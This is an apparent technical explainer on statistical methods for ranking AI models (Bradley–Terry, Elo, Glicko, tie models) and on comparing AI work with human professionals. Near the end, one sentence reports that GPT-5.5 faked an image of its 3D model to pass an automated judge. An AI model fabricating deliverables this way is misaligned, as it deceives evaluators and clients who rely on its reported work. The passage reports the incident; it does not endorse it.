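The sum has one term for each pair of competitors. Here w_ij is the number of times i beat j, and P_ij is i's win probability against j under the proposed ratings. The best fit is the set of ratings that maximizes ln L.

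The votes for the imaginary chatbots A, B and C fitted the model perfectly, which real votes never do. Suppose A and C had met 100 times instead of 14, and A had won 75. Taken alone, the three pairs now imply gaps of 70, 241 and 191 points. No three ratings can match all of these, because 70 and 241 add up to 311. The fit has to compromise:

| Pair | Result | Gap from this pair alone | Fitted gap | Fitted win probability |
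|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 of 100 | 70 | 32 | 54.6% |
| B over C | 160 of 200 | 241 | 213 | 77.3% |
| A over C | 75 of 100 | 191 | 245 | 80.4% |

If the ratings average 1000, A is at 1092, B at 1060 and C at 847. The votes are about eight times as likely under these ratings as under the old ones.

At the best fit, every competitor's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 60 + 75 = 135 votes, and its expected total is 54.6 + 80.4 = 135. The two match because the slope of ln L with respect to a competitor's rating is proportional to its actual wins minus its expected wins, and that slope must be zero at the peak. Checking that they match is also a quick test for new code.

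One simple way to find the peak starts with every strength at 1 and repeatedly applies

new strength of i = (wins of i) / Σ n_ij / (s_i + s_j)

where n_ij is the number of votes between i and j, s is a current strength, and the sum covers all of i's opponents. In the example, the first round gives A 135/100 = 1.35, B 200/150 = 1.33 and C 65/150 = 0.43. After ten rounds the gaps are within a point of their final values. As long as wins link all the competitors in both directions, ln L has a single peak once one rating or the average is fixed, so every correct program reaches the same gaps.

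### A competitor that has won every vote

A model that has won ten votes out of ten has no finite best-fit rating. Its expected wins would have to equal ten, but at any finite rating they are slightly less, so raising the rating always improves the likelihood. Similarly, if a model has lost every vote, lowering its rating always improves the likelihood. In the four-vote example from the Elo section, F and G get equal ratings whatever the order of the votes, but H lost both its votes and has no finite rating.

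Some programs hide the problem by stopping after a set number of steps and printing whatever large number they have reached. The usual fix is to subtract a penalty, λ Σ θ², from ln L, where θ is a rating measured from the centre of the scale in natural units of 174 Elo points each. This is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which θ follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(2λ). Arena, describing an extended version of its model, says the penalty prevents overfitting and ensures a single solution.

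The size of the penalty strongly affects an unbeaten model's rating. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes a typical fit with λ = 0.01, which corresponds to a prior with a standard deviation of 1,228 points. The table compares this with priors of 350 points (the usual starting RD in Glicko) and 100 points. It shows how far above its opponents an unbeaten model would be rated if all the opponents were at the centre of the scale.

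| Votes, all won | λ = 0.01 | Prior of 350 points | Prior of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 183 | 27 |
| 10 | 810 | 462 | 162 |
| 100 | 1,151 | 780 | 435 |

With λ = 0.01, the program will run, but a model with ten wins will top almost any leaderboard. It is more sensible to base the prior, like Glicko's starting RD, on how much earlier models have differed. The choice of prior hardly matters for models with hundreds of votes and a normal mix of wins and losses.

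### Why Chatbot Arena stopped using sequential Elo

When LMSYS changed its method in December 2023, it had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models. It gave two reasons why Elo's design didn't fit. Chess players around the world need to be able to update their ratings separately, but LMSYS held every vote in one place. Elo also allows for changes in a player's strength, but most of the models were fixed. Sequential Elo had, in addition, caused the problems with K and confidence intervals described earlier.

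LMSYS reported very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking from the two methods, so the gain was mainly in stability and the confidence intervals.

Because the new rating model assumes that strengths are fixed, LMSYS had to split GPT-4 into two entries. It had previously pooled all GPT-4 votes, although OpenAI had replaced the March version, GPT-4-0314, with GPT-4-0613 in June. Rated separately, the older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152. LMSYS suggested three possible reasons for the gap: users' prompts or voting habits might have changed over the summer, the March version had never faced the models added after July, or people might really prefer it. LMSYS brought the March version back to collect direct comparisons.

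After 1,000 new votes, the March version was still doing well against other models, but LMSYS had not yet determined which explanation was right. Fitting all votes at once stops their order from affecting the calculation, but it can't remove the effect of a real change in the voters or the prompts.

### What Arena-Rank does

Arena (formerly LMArena), the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, publishes its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank. The company announced it as the code behind all its leaderboards and said it ran over 30 times faster than the old version. Arena-Rank fits the Bradley–Terry model, calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of by resampling, and can include other features of a vote, such as the style of the responses.

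Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that since July 2025 Arena has also weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of comparison appears. New models have few votes and retired ones can't collect more, so without weights the most common comparisons would dominate the fit.

In the example above, the pair B and C has 200 votes and the other two pairs have 100 each. Giving the three pairs equal total weight changes the fitted gaps from 32, 213 and 245 points to 39, 196 and 235. The weights change the result only because these votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry curve exactly.

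Reweighting reduces precision. If one pair has 1,000 votes and another has 100, an average that weights the two pairs equally is only as precise as an average of 364 equally weighted votes. Arena reported wider intervals and more tied ranks after the change.

The Bradley–Terry formula also leaves room for corrections. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In those votes it found a bias towards the left-hand response, and another towards models made by the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. It added a term for each to the fit. With such a term, the win probability is

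P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + h)/400))

where D is the rating gap and h is an advantage in points that the program estimates along with the ratings. For the earlier example of judges who pick the left-hand output 55% of the time, h is 35, and the correction keeps those points out of the models' ratings.

Arena filters votes before fitting the ratings. It limits the number of votes from very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. It also removes votes from conversations in which the user tried to learn a model's identity, which are under 4% of the total. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Arena keeps votes from comparisons with retired models because they still help to rate the models that faced them.

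### Estimating each judge's reliability

Instead of removing unreliable judges, a program can estimate how reliable each one is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j, according to judge k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_k (R_i − R_j)))

R is a model's rating, and θ_k measures how sharply judge k distinguishes between models. If an average judge has a 76% chance of choosing the stronger model when the gap is 200 points, a judge with twice the average θ treats that gap as 400 points and chooses the stronger model 91% of the time. A judge with θ = 0 votes at random, and one with a negative θ tends to prefer the models that others reject.

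The program estimates the ratings and all the θ values together. This creates a new ambiguity, because reversing the ranking and changing the sign of every θ gives the same likelihood. Liu and colleagues therefore require the θ values to add up to 1, which assumes that most judges vote sensibly. Without this rule, five runs from random starting points produced one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times.

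The method was tested on 4,321 Arena votes from April to June 2023, covering 20 models and the 42 judges with at least 50 votes each. On held-out votes, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.1238 for Elo averaged over 1,000 orders of the votes, 0.1234 for a plain fit to all votes and 0.1208 for a fit with the judge parameters. Adding the judge parameters therefore reduced the error of the plain fit by 2.1%, which is about the same size as the variation between repeated tests.

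The method was more useful against bad votes. Liu and colleagues corrupted some judges' votes by reversing them, changing them at random or turning them all into ties. When the corruption affected the rankings, modelling the judges reduced disagreement with the original ranking to about 30% of the level under the other methods. The method gave nearly all the corrupted judges a negative θ.

A low θ shows only that a judge disagrees with the majority. A specialist who spots errors that most people miss would look unreliable, as would someone from a group with different tastes. The method also needs many votes per judge, so it suits a paid panel better than an open website. The original dataset had 33,000 conversations from 13,000 internet addresses, and the 50-vote minimum excluded about 87% of the conversations.

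### Ways to count ties

The Bradley–Terry likelihood has no probability for a tie, so LMSYS's half-win rule is a convention that keeps the model simple. Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. With strengths a and b, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 uses

P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

and assigns the remaining probability to a tie. The idea is that a judge sees no difference unless the gap exceeds a threshold, which ν sets. The Davidson model of 1970 uses

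P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

In both models, ties become rarer as the rating gap grows, but they fall faster under Rao–Kupper. If two equal competitors tie a third of the time, ν is 2 in the Rao–Kupper model and 1 in the Davidson model. At a 200-point gap, the chance of a tie is then 25% under Rao–Kupper and 30% under Davidson.

A program can also ignore ties altogether. The choice changes what a point means. Take again a record of 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses for A:

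| Treatment of ties | Rating gap |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 100 |
| Rao–Kupper | 110 |
| Davidson | 143 |
| Ignored | 143 |

The 100-point gap correctly predicts A's expected score of 64%, and the 143-point gap correctly predicts A's 69% share of the votes with a winner. Ratings from leaderboards that count ties differently are therefore not directly comparable. The same problem arises within a leaderboard that mixes types of vote. Arena's converted chats include only votes for one side or the other, so the same preferences would produce a larger gap there than in ordinary comparisons, where voters can declare a tie.

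Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, tested these models on 1.37 million Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties, covering 129 chatbots. A single ν for all pairs predicted ties poorly, since some chatbots tie much more often than their ratings suggest. They therefore gave each pair its own ν, calculated from parameters for the two chatbots. With ten such parameters per chatbot, the model has 1,419 parameters instead of 130.

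Ameli and colleagues fitted the models to 90% of the votes and predicted the rest. For Rao–Kupper, the typical error in the number of ties per pair fell from 67 to 32 with ten numbers per chatbot, but rose again to 66 with twenty. The largest version fitted the original votes best, so it had learned noise. On new votes, the best versions roughly halved the error for ties. The improvements of up to a hundredfold that Ameli and colleagues describe are on the votes used to fit the model.

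The treatment of ties made little difference to the top of the ranking. The leading chatbots ranked similarly under all the models that Ameli and colleagues compared, while lower-ranked ones moved more. An explicit tie model is therefore useful mainly for predicting how often two competitors will tie.

### Does skipping ties improve predictions?

A vote-by-vote system can ignore a tie by leaving both ratings unchanged. Tang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that answer questions about images. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes.

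Their program went through the votes in order of time and predicted each result before using it to update the ratings. It predicted a tie if the two win probabilities differed by less than a set margin, which they tuned on the first 5% of the votes. The accuracy figures include ties even when the ratings ignored them. These are the results for two of the datasets, with the average gain across all three in the last column:

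| System | Search, all votes used | Search, ties skipped | Images, all votes used | Images, ties skipped | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 3.0% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 0.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated per vote | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.5% | 0.5% |

Skipping ties improved predictions, though the gain was tiny for every system except Elo. Fewer updates alone don't explain the gain, because skipping the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference. Skipping ties also improved the prediction of ties at every margin that Tang and colleagues tried.

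A likely reason is that a tie is weak evidence of the gap between two models. Counting each tie as half a win for both models pulls their ratings together, but ties were about equally common at almost all rating gaps. They were rarer, by 4% to 11%, only among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps. That fits Davidson's model, in which ties decline slowly as the gap grows, better than Rao–Kupper's, in which they decline faster, although neither in its original form predicted ties well for Ameli and colleagues.

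Accuracy doesn't show whether the probabilities are right. A correct prediction counts the same whether the system gave it a probability of 60% or 95%. An operator who skips ties should state that the ratings predict only votes with a winner, and report the share of ties separately.

Elo trailed the other systems by a median of 3.6 percentage points, while the other three were within about half a point of each other. This looks like evidence against Elo, but the "Bradley–Terry" system in this test wasn't a fit to all votes. It updated two ratings after each vote with a formula of the same form as Elo's:

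R′ = R + η(S − E)

R is in natural units, so η plays the same role as K, with K = 174η. The system that uses η treated a tie as a win and a loss together, which moves the ratings twice as far, relative to a win, as Elo's half win does. Otherwise, the two systems differ only in step size. Tang and colleagues reported tuning the margin for ties but not K, so Elo may have done worse because its K was too large. The results support choosing the step size carefully, but they don't show how a full Bradley–Terry fit would have done.

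### Four systems on the same votes

Daynauth and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry fit to all votes with Elo, Glicko and a Markov chain method. The Markov chain method follows an imaginary walker that moves among the models. At each step, the walker picks one of the current model's past comparisons at random and goes to the winner with 80% probability, or to the loser otherwise. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends at that model.

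They used two datasets. One had 244,978 Arena votes, spread very unevenly across 57 models. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, each of which appeared in 501 to 529 comparisons.

Their first test used triples of models in which voters mostly preferred i to j and j to k. A ranking preserved the triple if it put the three in that order. For the second test, they computed ratings from 75% of the votes, predicted the other 25%, and scored the predictions using F1, where a perfect score is 1.

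| System | Triples preserved, Arena | Triples preserved, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The systems were nearly level on SLAM. Its percentages correspond to 62 to 68 of 120 triples, so the best and worst systems differ by six triples, and the F1 scores differ by 0.01. When every model has about the same number of comparisons against the same opponents, a plain win rate ranks the models in almost the same order as any of these systems.

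They then varied the settings of Elo, Glicko and the Markov chain, trying 100 values for each. Elo's F1 changed the most, and its best K was below the common value of 32. Glicko's scores were steady. The Bradley–Terry fit had no settings to vary. On SLAM, Daynauth and colleagues also ran Elo with K = 25 twice, averaging each run over 10,000 random vote orders, and two models still changed places between the runs. Those models were presumably almost level. If so, the unstable ranking fairly reflects the votes, and a leaderboard should list them as tied.

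From these results, Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small datasets and for large, evenly distributed ones, and Glicko for large, uneven ones. They worry that Bradley–Terry can place a new model too high after a few lucky wins, while Glicko's rating deviation limits its rise. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* repeats the advice and quotes one of the researchers, Jason Mars: "You need many, many games to know what the truth is".

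### Does the evidence favour Glicko for uneven data?

Glicko did not come first in either test on the Arena votes, although Daynauth and colleagues recommend it for large, uneven datasets like this one. It preserved 57% of triples, against 77% for Bradley–Terry and 68% for Elo. Its F1 of 0.88 was higher than Bradley–Terry's 0.82 but lower than Elo's 0.90. In their summary table, Daynauth and colleagues nevertheless rate Glicko's preservation of triples as "good" on both types of dataset.

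The test of triples has a weakness, since it counts every majority as correct. SLAM has about 52 votes per pair, and a model that would win 55% of votes in the long run will still lose the majority of 52 votes about one time in five. Even a correct ranking would therefore fail the test on some triples. On Arena most pairs have more votes, so the 20-point difference between Bradley–Terry and Glicko is harder to dismiss as chance. Part of it could come from how the votes were divided into rating periods, because Glicko ignores the strength of opponents when too many votes fall into one early period.

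The F1 scores are harder to interpret. F1 usually measures how well a program sorts items into two classes. Here it compares the number of votes a model was expected to win against an opponent with the number it did win. The smaller number counts as the overlap. Dividing the overlap by the expected wins gives the precision, dividing it by the actual wins gives the recall, and F1 combines the two:

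F1 = 2 × min(expected, actual) / (expected + actual)

If a model wins 60 of 100 held-out votes, a program that predicted 50 scores 0.91. So a program that predicts an even split for every pair, and therefore ranks nothing, can score about as well as the best system did on Arena if most pairs are fairly close. The score also depends on which model's wins are counted. If a model is expected to win 90 of 100 votes and wins 80, the prediction scores 0.94, but counting the opponent's wins (10 expected, 20 actual) gives 0.67.

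Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's low F1 on Arena to its overestimating models that win most of their votes. Their example is GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses and scored 0.82 under Bradley–Terry and 0.95 under Elo. But a Bradley–Terry fit always makes a model's total expected wins equal its actual wins in the votes used for the fit. In a random quarter of these votes, the model's expected wins should total about 3,070, and chance would typically move the actual total by only about 30. The fit could overestimate the model against some opponents and underestimate it against others, but it shouldn't overestimate it overall.

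Ties may be responsible. The paper's Bradley–Terry likelihood has no term for them, while its version of Elo counts them as half a win. If the program estimated win probabilities only from votes with a winner, then multiplied them by a number of comparisons that included ties, it would predict too many wins for strong models. Whatever the cause, the difference in F1 isn't good evidence that Bradley–Terry ranks uneven data badly.

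A better measure is log loss, which scores each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the result that occurred. Lower is better. The score for predicting an even split is 0.693 per vote, and the score for a confident mistake is much higher. The score is the same whichever side of a comparison the probability is stated for. By this measure, Arena votes are hard for any system to predict. The Bradley–Terry model that Ameli and colleagues fitted to votes with a winner had a log loss of 0.635, only 8% lower than predicting an even split, even on the votes used to fit it.

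The concern about new models is reasonable, but Glicko isn't the only answer to it and may not be the best one. Suppose a new model wins 8 of its first 10 votes against established models rated 1500:

| Method | New model's rating |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no prior | 1741 |
| Bradley–Terry, prior of 350 points | 1710 |
| Glicko, starting RD 350 | 1690 |
| Bradley–Terry, prior of 100 points | 1596 |

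With its usual starting RD, Glicko rates the new model only 51 points lower than the plain fit does. A Bradley–Terry fit with a tighter prior lowers the rating much more, and Glicko would too if it started with a smaller RD. The width of the prior matters more than the choice between the two systems. These differences should have had little effect on the Arena test, because even the model with the fewest votes had 954.

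A leaderboard can also leave the rating unchanged and use its uncertainty. For the new model above, the 95% interval of the plain fit runs from about 1472 to 2010. According to TTS Arena's *Ranking*, this leaderboard for synthetic speech fits Bradley–Terry to all its votes and sorts the models by the lower end of the interval. The new model would be listed at 1472, below the established models it has mostly beaten, until it had more votes. Arena instead sorts models by rating and shows the range of ranks that the intervals allow.

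Sorting models by the lower end of their intervals changes little once every model has plenty of votes. In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, ten models have intervals from 12 to 32 points wide. Sorting them by the lower end would swap only the sixth and seventh, whose ratings are 0.3 points apart.

### Choosing a system

The best system also depends on how many votes there are. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that results in many real games depart significantly from the Bradley–Terry model, yet Elo often predicts them well. With few results per competitor, a simple model that learns quickly can predict better than a more flexible one. Errors from the simple model's assumptions matter more as results accumulate.

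| Situation | Suitable system |
|---|---|
| Fixed model versions, all votes on file | Bradley–Terry with a small penalty |
| Some models have few votes or have won them all | Bradley–Terry with a prior based on earlier models, showing intervals |
| Hosted models that may change | Glicko with a positive c, or Bradley–Terry fitted to recent votes |
| Ratings must change after every vote | Glicko with c near zero for fixed models |
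| Judges rank several outputs at once | Plackett–Luce, or TrueSkill for live updates |
| A panel whose members each cast 50 votes or more | Bradley–Terry with a reliability parameter per judge |
| Predictions must include ties | Davidson or Rao–Kupper, with extra tie parameters only if they help on held-out votes |
| Voters want to see a score move | Elo as a display, with a Bradley–Terry fit for the official ranking |

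An operator who is unsure which system to use can fit two or three of them to the older votes and compare their log loss on the newest votes, counting ties the same way for each. If the losses are nearly equal, the system with the fewest settings is the easiest to explain and check.

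## Rating AI systems against human work

Elo, Glicko and Bradley–Terry can include human work with no change to their formulas. The operator collects a human output for each prompt, enters these outputs as one competitor called the human reference, and shows them to judges in the same way as the models' outputs. The difficulty is choosing who produces the human work and how long they have, because the same model may rank above a crowdworker with ten minutes and below a specialist with a week.

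### Two early human references

In 2022 Bai and colleagues hired writers on Upwork, a freelance platform, to write both sides of near-ideal conversations with an assistant. They removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had two of their own models each write a replacement. For each replacement, they generated 17 replies and used the one their preference model ranked in the middle, to avoid an unusually lucky reply. Crowdworkers then ranked the writer's reply and the two models' replies.

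The crowdworkers preferred the responses of the model trained to be helpful and harmless over the writers' responses 56% of the time, which puts the writers 42 points below that model. They preferred those of the model trained only to be helpful 51% of the time, which puts the writers 7 points below it. These gaps didn't fit the two models' ratings elsewhere, so Bai and colleagues drew the writers as a wide band on their chart. They suspected that the prompts were responsible. The writers had made up their own, which differed from what crowdworkers usually asked, and many were "softball questions" that suit a model.

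*Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 characters in a simulated town, each controlled by a language model. One hundred people ranked answers to interview questions by believability. The answers came from the full system, three versions with parts of the memory removed, and crowdworkers who had watched a replay of a character's life and answered in its voice. The full system had a TrueSkill rating of 29.89, and the crowdworkers had 22.95. With TrueSkill's standard settings, that gap implies that the full system would win about 88% of comparisons against the crowdworkers.

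The crowdworkers' answers were a low standard for comparison. Each character had one crowdworker, and four of the 25 sets of answers failed a basic check for coherent sentences in the character's voice, so other workers redid them. The researchers wanted to test for basic competence and did not present the crowdworkers as experts. They also described the full system's lead over its weakest version as eight standard deviations, but these standard deviations measure uncertainty in the ratings and shrink as more people vote. The lead implies that the full system would win about 93% of comparisons with the weakest version.

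### One writer or a pool

The human rating describes whoever wrote the human outputs, whether that is one person or a mixture of many. Suppose strong writers have a true rating of 1200, weak writers 800 and a model 1100. The model will win 36% of its votes against strong writers and 85% against weak ones. The next table shows the result when an operator enters all the writers as one competitor and rates them from votes comparing their outputs with this model's.

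| Share of outputs by strong writers | Model's win rate against the pool | Pool's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 1200 |
| 80% | 46% | 1129 |
| 50% | 60% | 1026 |
| 20% | 75% | 908 |
| 0% | 85% | 800 |

With an even mix of the two groups, the model beats the pooled human writers in 60% of votes, but the strong writers beat the model in 64% of theirs. The pool's rating of 1026 therefore describes neither group. Changing only which writers are recruited can move the pool's rating from below the model's to above it.

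The pool's rating also depends on its opponents. A model rated 1200 would win 70% of its votes against the even mix, which implies a pool rating of 1049, while a model rated 800 would win 30%, which implies 951. No single rating fits both results, so a Bradley–Terry fit will give a compromise that depends on which models the pool was compared with most often.

Recording who wrote each output lets an analyst compare the writers later. Rating each writer separately takes many votes, because a rating from 50 evenly matched votes has a standard error of about 49 points. Grouping writers by experience is more practical, provided the operator defines the groups before seeing any results.

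Pooling prompts can hide just as much variation. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared AI and human writing in the styles of 30 authors. On style, they preferred the AI 98% of the time for Roxane Gay (676 rating points above the human writers) but only 18% of the time for Tony Tulathimutte (263 points below). The figures for each author come from 72 judgements, too few to be precise but enough to rule out chance as the explanation for such a difference. College-educated general readers made 63 of the 72 judgements and readers with graduate training in writing made the other nine, so the combined figures mostly reflect general readers' taste.

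### Time, pay, length and format

A comparison with human work should describe who did the work, how long they had and what they earned. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with freelancers on 240 projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while an AI deliverable cost $2.34 on average. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience averaged about seven hours per task.

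Both designs gave the human side some advantages. The professionals who supplied the work also supplied the briefs, so they knew exactly what each brief meant. Mazeika and colleagues also reviewed and filtered the freelancers' projects, so every human deliverable was complete and usable. They did not filter the AI agents' work this way, and 17.6% of those deliverables contained corrupted files. This design is reasonable for testing whether AI can match successful professional work, but it can't show how AI compares with an average hired freelancer, who sometimes delivers late or badly.

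If the human replies are always shorter and judges prefer longer ones as often as Du and colleagues' listeners did, length alone could give the models a 45-point advantage. The simplest precaution is to give people and models the same word limit, file type and template before they start work, since cutting the longer output afterwards could damage it. The operator should also say whether the human writers could use AI tools, because the "human" rating may partly reflect a model's work if they did.

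### Whether judges can tell which output is human

Mazeika and colleagues' judges always knew which deliverable was the human one, because it was their standard for acceptable work. They had also studied common flaws in AI work. This may have made them stricter with the AI agents than a client would be. The researchers checked every case in which judges had accepted AI work, but they looked for wrong rejections in only 50 randomly chosen comparisons. They found none, which still allows an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's acceptance rate of 2.5%.

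GDPval's experts saw unlabelled work, but they may have recognised the source of some of it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Recognising AI work doesn't necessarily make people vote against it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so thinking about the source may have influenced the preference. It is safer to ask for the preference first and the source on a later screen. The analyst can then compare the model's win rates when judges guessed the source correctly and when they didn't. A large difference suggests that recognition affects preferences, although the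 easily recognised outputs may also differ in quality from the rest.

Another option is to remove the clues. *ReviewerToo* (2025) removed names and standardised the formatting before an AI judge compared human and AI peer reviews. This works for short text, but for slides or reports it removes part of what people are judging. GDPval's experts liked Claude Opus 4.1's work partly for its layout, so a plain-text comparison would have measured something different.

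### The human reference as an anchor

If the operator fixes the human reference at 1000, every other rating converts into an expected score against it. A model at 1200, for example, should score 76%. Stored human outputs make a stable anchor because they never change. But if the operator later adds work by better writers and keeps the pool at 1000, every model's rating will fall.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings in this way, using comparisons between agents as well as comparisons with the freelancers' work. They also reported the automation rate, the share of projects in which judges found the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The two measures disagree:

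| Agent | Rating (human = 1000) | Score implied by the rating | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 509 | 5.6% | 2.5% |
| Grok 4 | 468 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | 454 | 4.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 441 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 411 | 3.3% | 0.8% |

The ratings imply scores roughly two to four times the direct rates, even though the direct rate counts a tie as a full success. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit can't overrate every agent against humans in this way, because it matches the human reference's expected wins to its actual wins. A penalty on extreme ratings could explain the difference, though the paper's description of the fit doesn't mention one.

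Comparisons with such a distant anchor also give little information. Manus's 2.5% is six projects out of 240, so in a rating based on that result alone, one more accepted project would add almost 30 points. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, sensibly ranks agents directly by automation rate. Claude Fable 5 leads it with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3%.

### A 60% win rate with twenty direct votes

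A rating can imply a win rate over humans even if judges have hardly compared the model with human work. Suppose an operator has these votes for two models, M and N, and a human reference:

| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M against N | 400 | M wins 246 |
| N against the human reference | 400 | N wins 200 |
| M against the human reference | 20 | M wins 9 |

With the human reference at 1000, a Bradley–Terry fit gives N a rating of 995 and M a rating of 1071. M's rating implies a 60% win rate over humans, but M won only nine of its 20 direct votes against them (45%). That result is still consistent with the rating, since a model with a true win rate of 60% would win nine or fewer of 20 votes about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the direct win rate is 26% to 66%.

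The 60% is therefore a prediction based almost entirely on M's wins over N. It assumes the strengths that beat N will work equally well against people. That could be wrong if, for example, M beats N by avoiding a habit that annoys judges, and human writers don't have that habit either.

Now suppose the operator collects 180 more direct votes and M again wins 45%, for a total of 90 wins out of 200. The new fit gives M a rating of 1023, which still implies a 53% win rate over humans, but the direct votes favour the human work, with an interval of 38% to 52% for M's win rate. An operator who announced only the rating would be claiming that M beats humans while leaving out this contrary result. Operators should therefore publish both results together: "rating 1023, implied win rate 53%; direct result 90 wins in 200 votes, 45%".

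### GDPval's direct win rates

Patwardhan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing every model directly with professionals. They ran each model three times on 220 tasks, and three experts graded each result, for 1,980 comparisons per model. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of them. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* reports about 74% for the top model.

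The poster treats 50% as parity, which overrates the models when ties count as successes. Two equally good competitors that tie 10% of the time will each win or tie 55% of their comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. If ties made up 10 percentage points of that, counting each tie as half a win would give it a score of 42.6%, which is 52 Elo points below the professionals. Treating the full 47.6% as its score would put it only 17 Elo points below.

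Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but rates only models, not human work, so its ratings don't show how models compare with professionals. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, which implies an 82% win rate against DeepSeek's model.

### When an AI model is the judge

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) describes a tournament in which 912 economics papers written by AI competed with 43 papers from two leading journals. The human papers won 82.9% of their comparisons with AI papers, equivalent to a rating lead of 274 points. But the judge was an AI model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It read each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the organisers recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed. This controls for position, but can't show whether economists would agree with the model. The human papers had also passed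 peer review, while the AI papers came from an automated pipeline.

AI judges can rank models well and still misjudge how their work compares with human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index. Its developers adjusted it to match human judges' acceptance rate for earlier models, then tried it on newer ones. It ranked the newer models in nearly the right order, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

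### What a rating above the human reference supports

If a model is rated above the human reference and the direct votes agree, the result supports the claim that these judges preferred its outputs to these people's outputs on these prompts. Changing the prompts, the people or the question can change the result greatly. GPT-5 had a win rate of about 39% against professionals in GDPval, which puts it 78 points below them, but its direct rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%, a gap of about 700 points. Mazeika and colleagues left most writing projects out of the index because AI could already do many of them, and included many visual and audio projects that agents found difficult.

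A vote also doesn't record how bad the losing output was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losses. The most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. A rating counts all of these as the same loss. An employer might reasonably prefer a person who wins fewer comparisons but never makes a catastrophic mistake.

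Winning on a complete brief is also easier than doing the whole job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not imply AI can automate whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

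## Saying how certain a ranking is

A rating of 1500 can come from 50 votes or from 50,000, so leaderboards usually show an interval beside it, such as 1500 ± 10. If a model's n votes all come from matches against equally strong opponents whose ratings are known, the standard error of its rating is 347/√n points and the 95% interval is about ±681/√n. Real intervals are close to this. On a recent Arena text leaderboard, models with 4,273, 20,779 and 84,375 votes had intervals of ±10, ±5 and ±3, and the formula gives ±10, ±5 and ±2.

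### Four ways to calculate an interval

Glicko's interval, 1.96 RDs on either side of the rating, needs no extra calculation. It is accurate if the votes are independent and follow the win-probability curve, if c matches how much the competitor changes, and if the errors in different competitors' ratings are unrelated.

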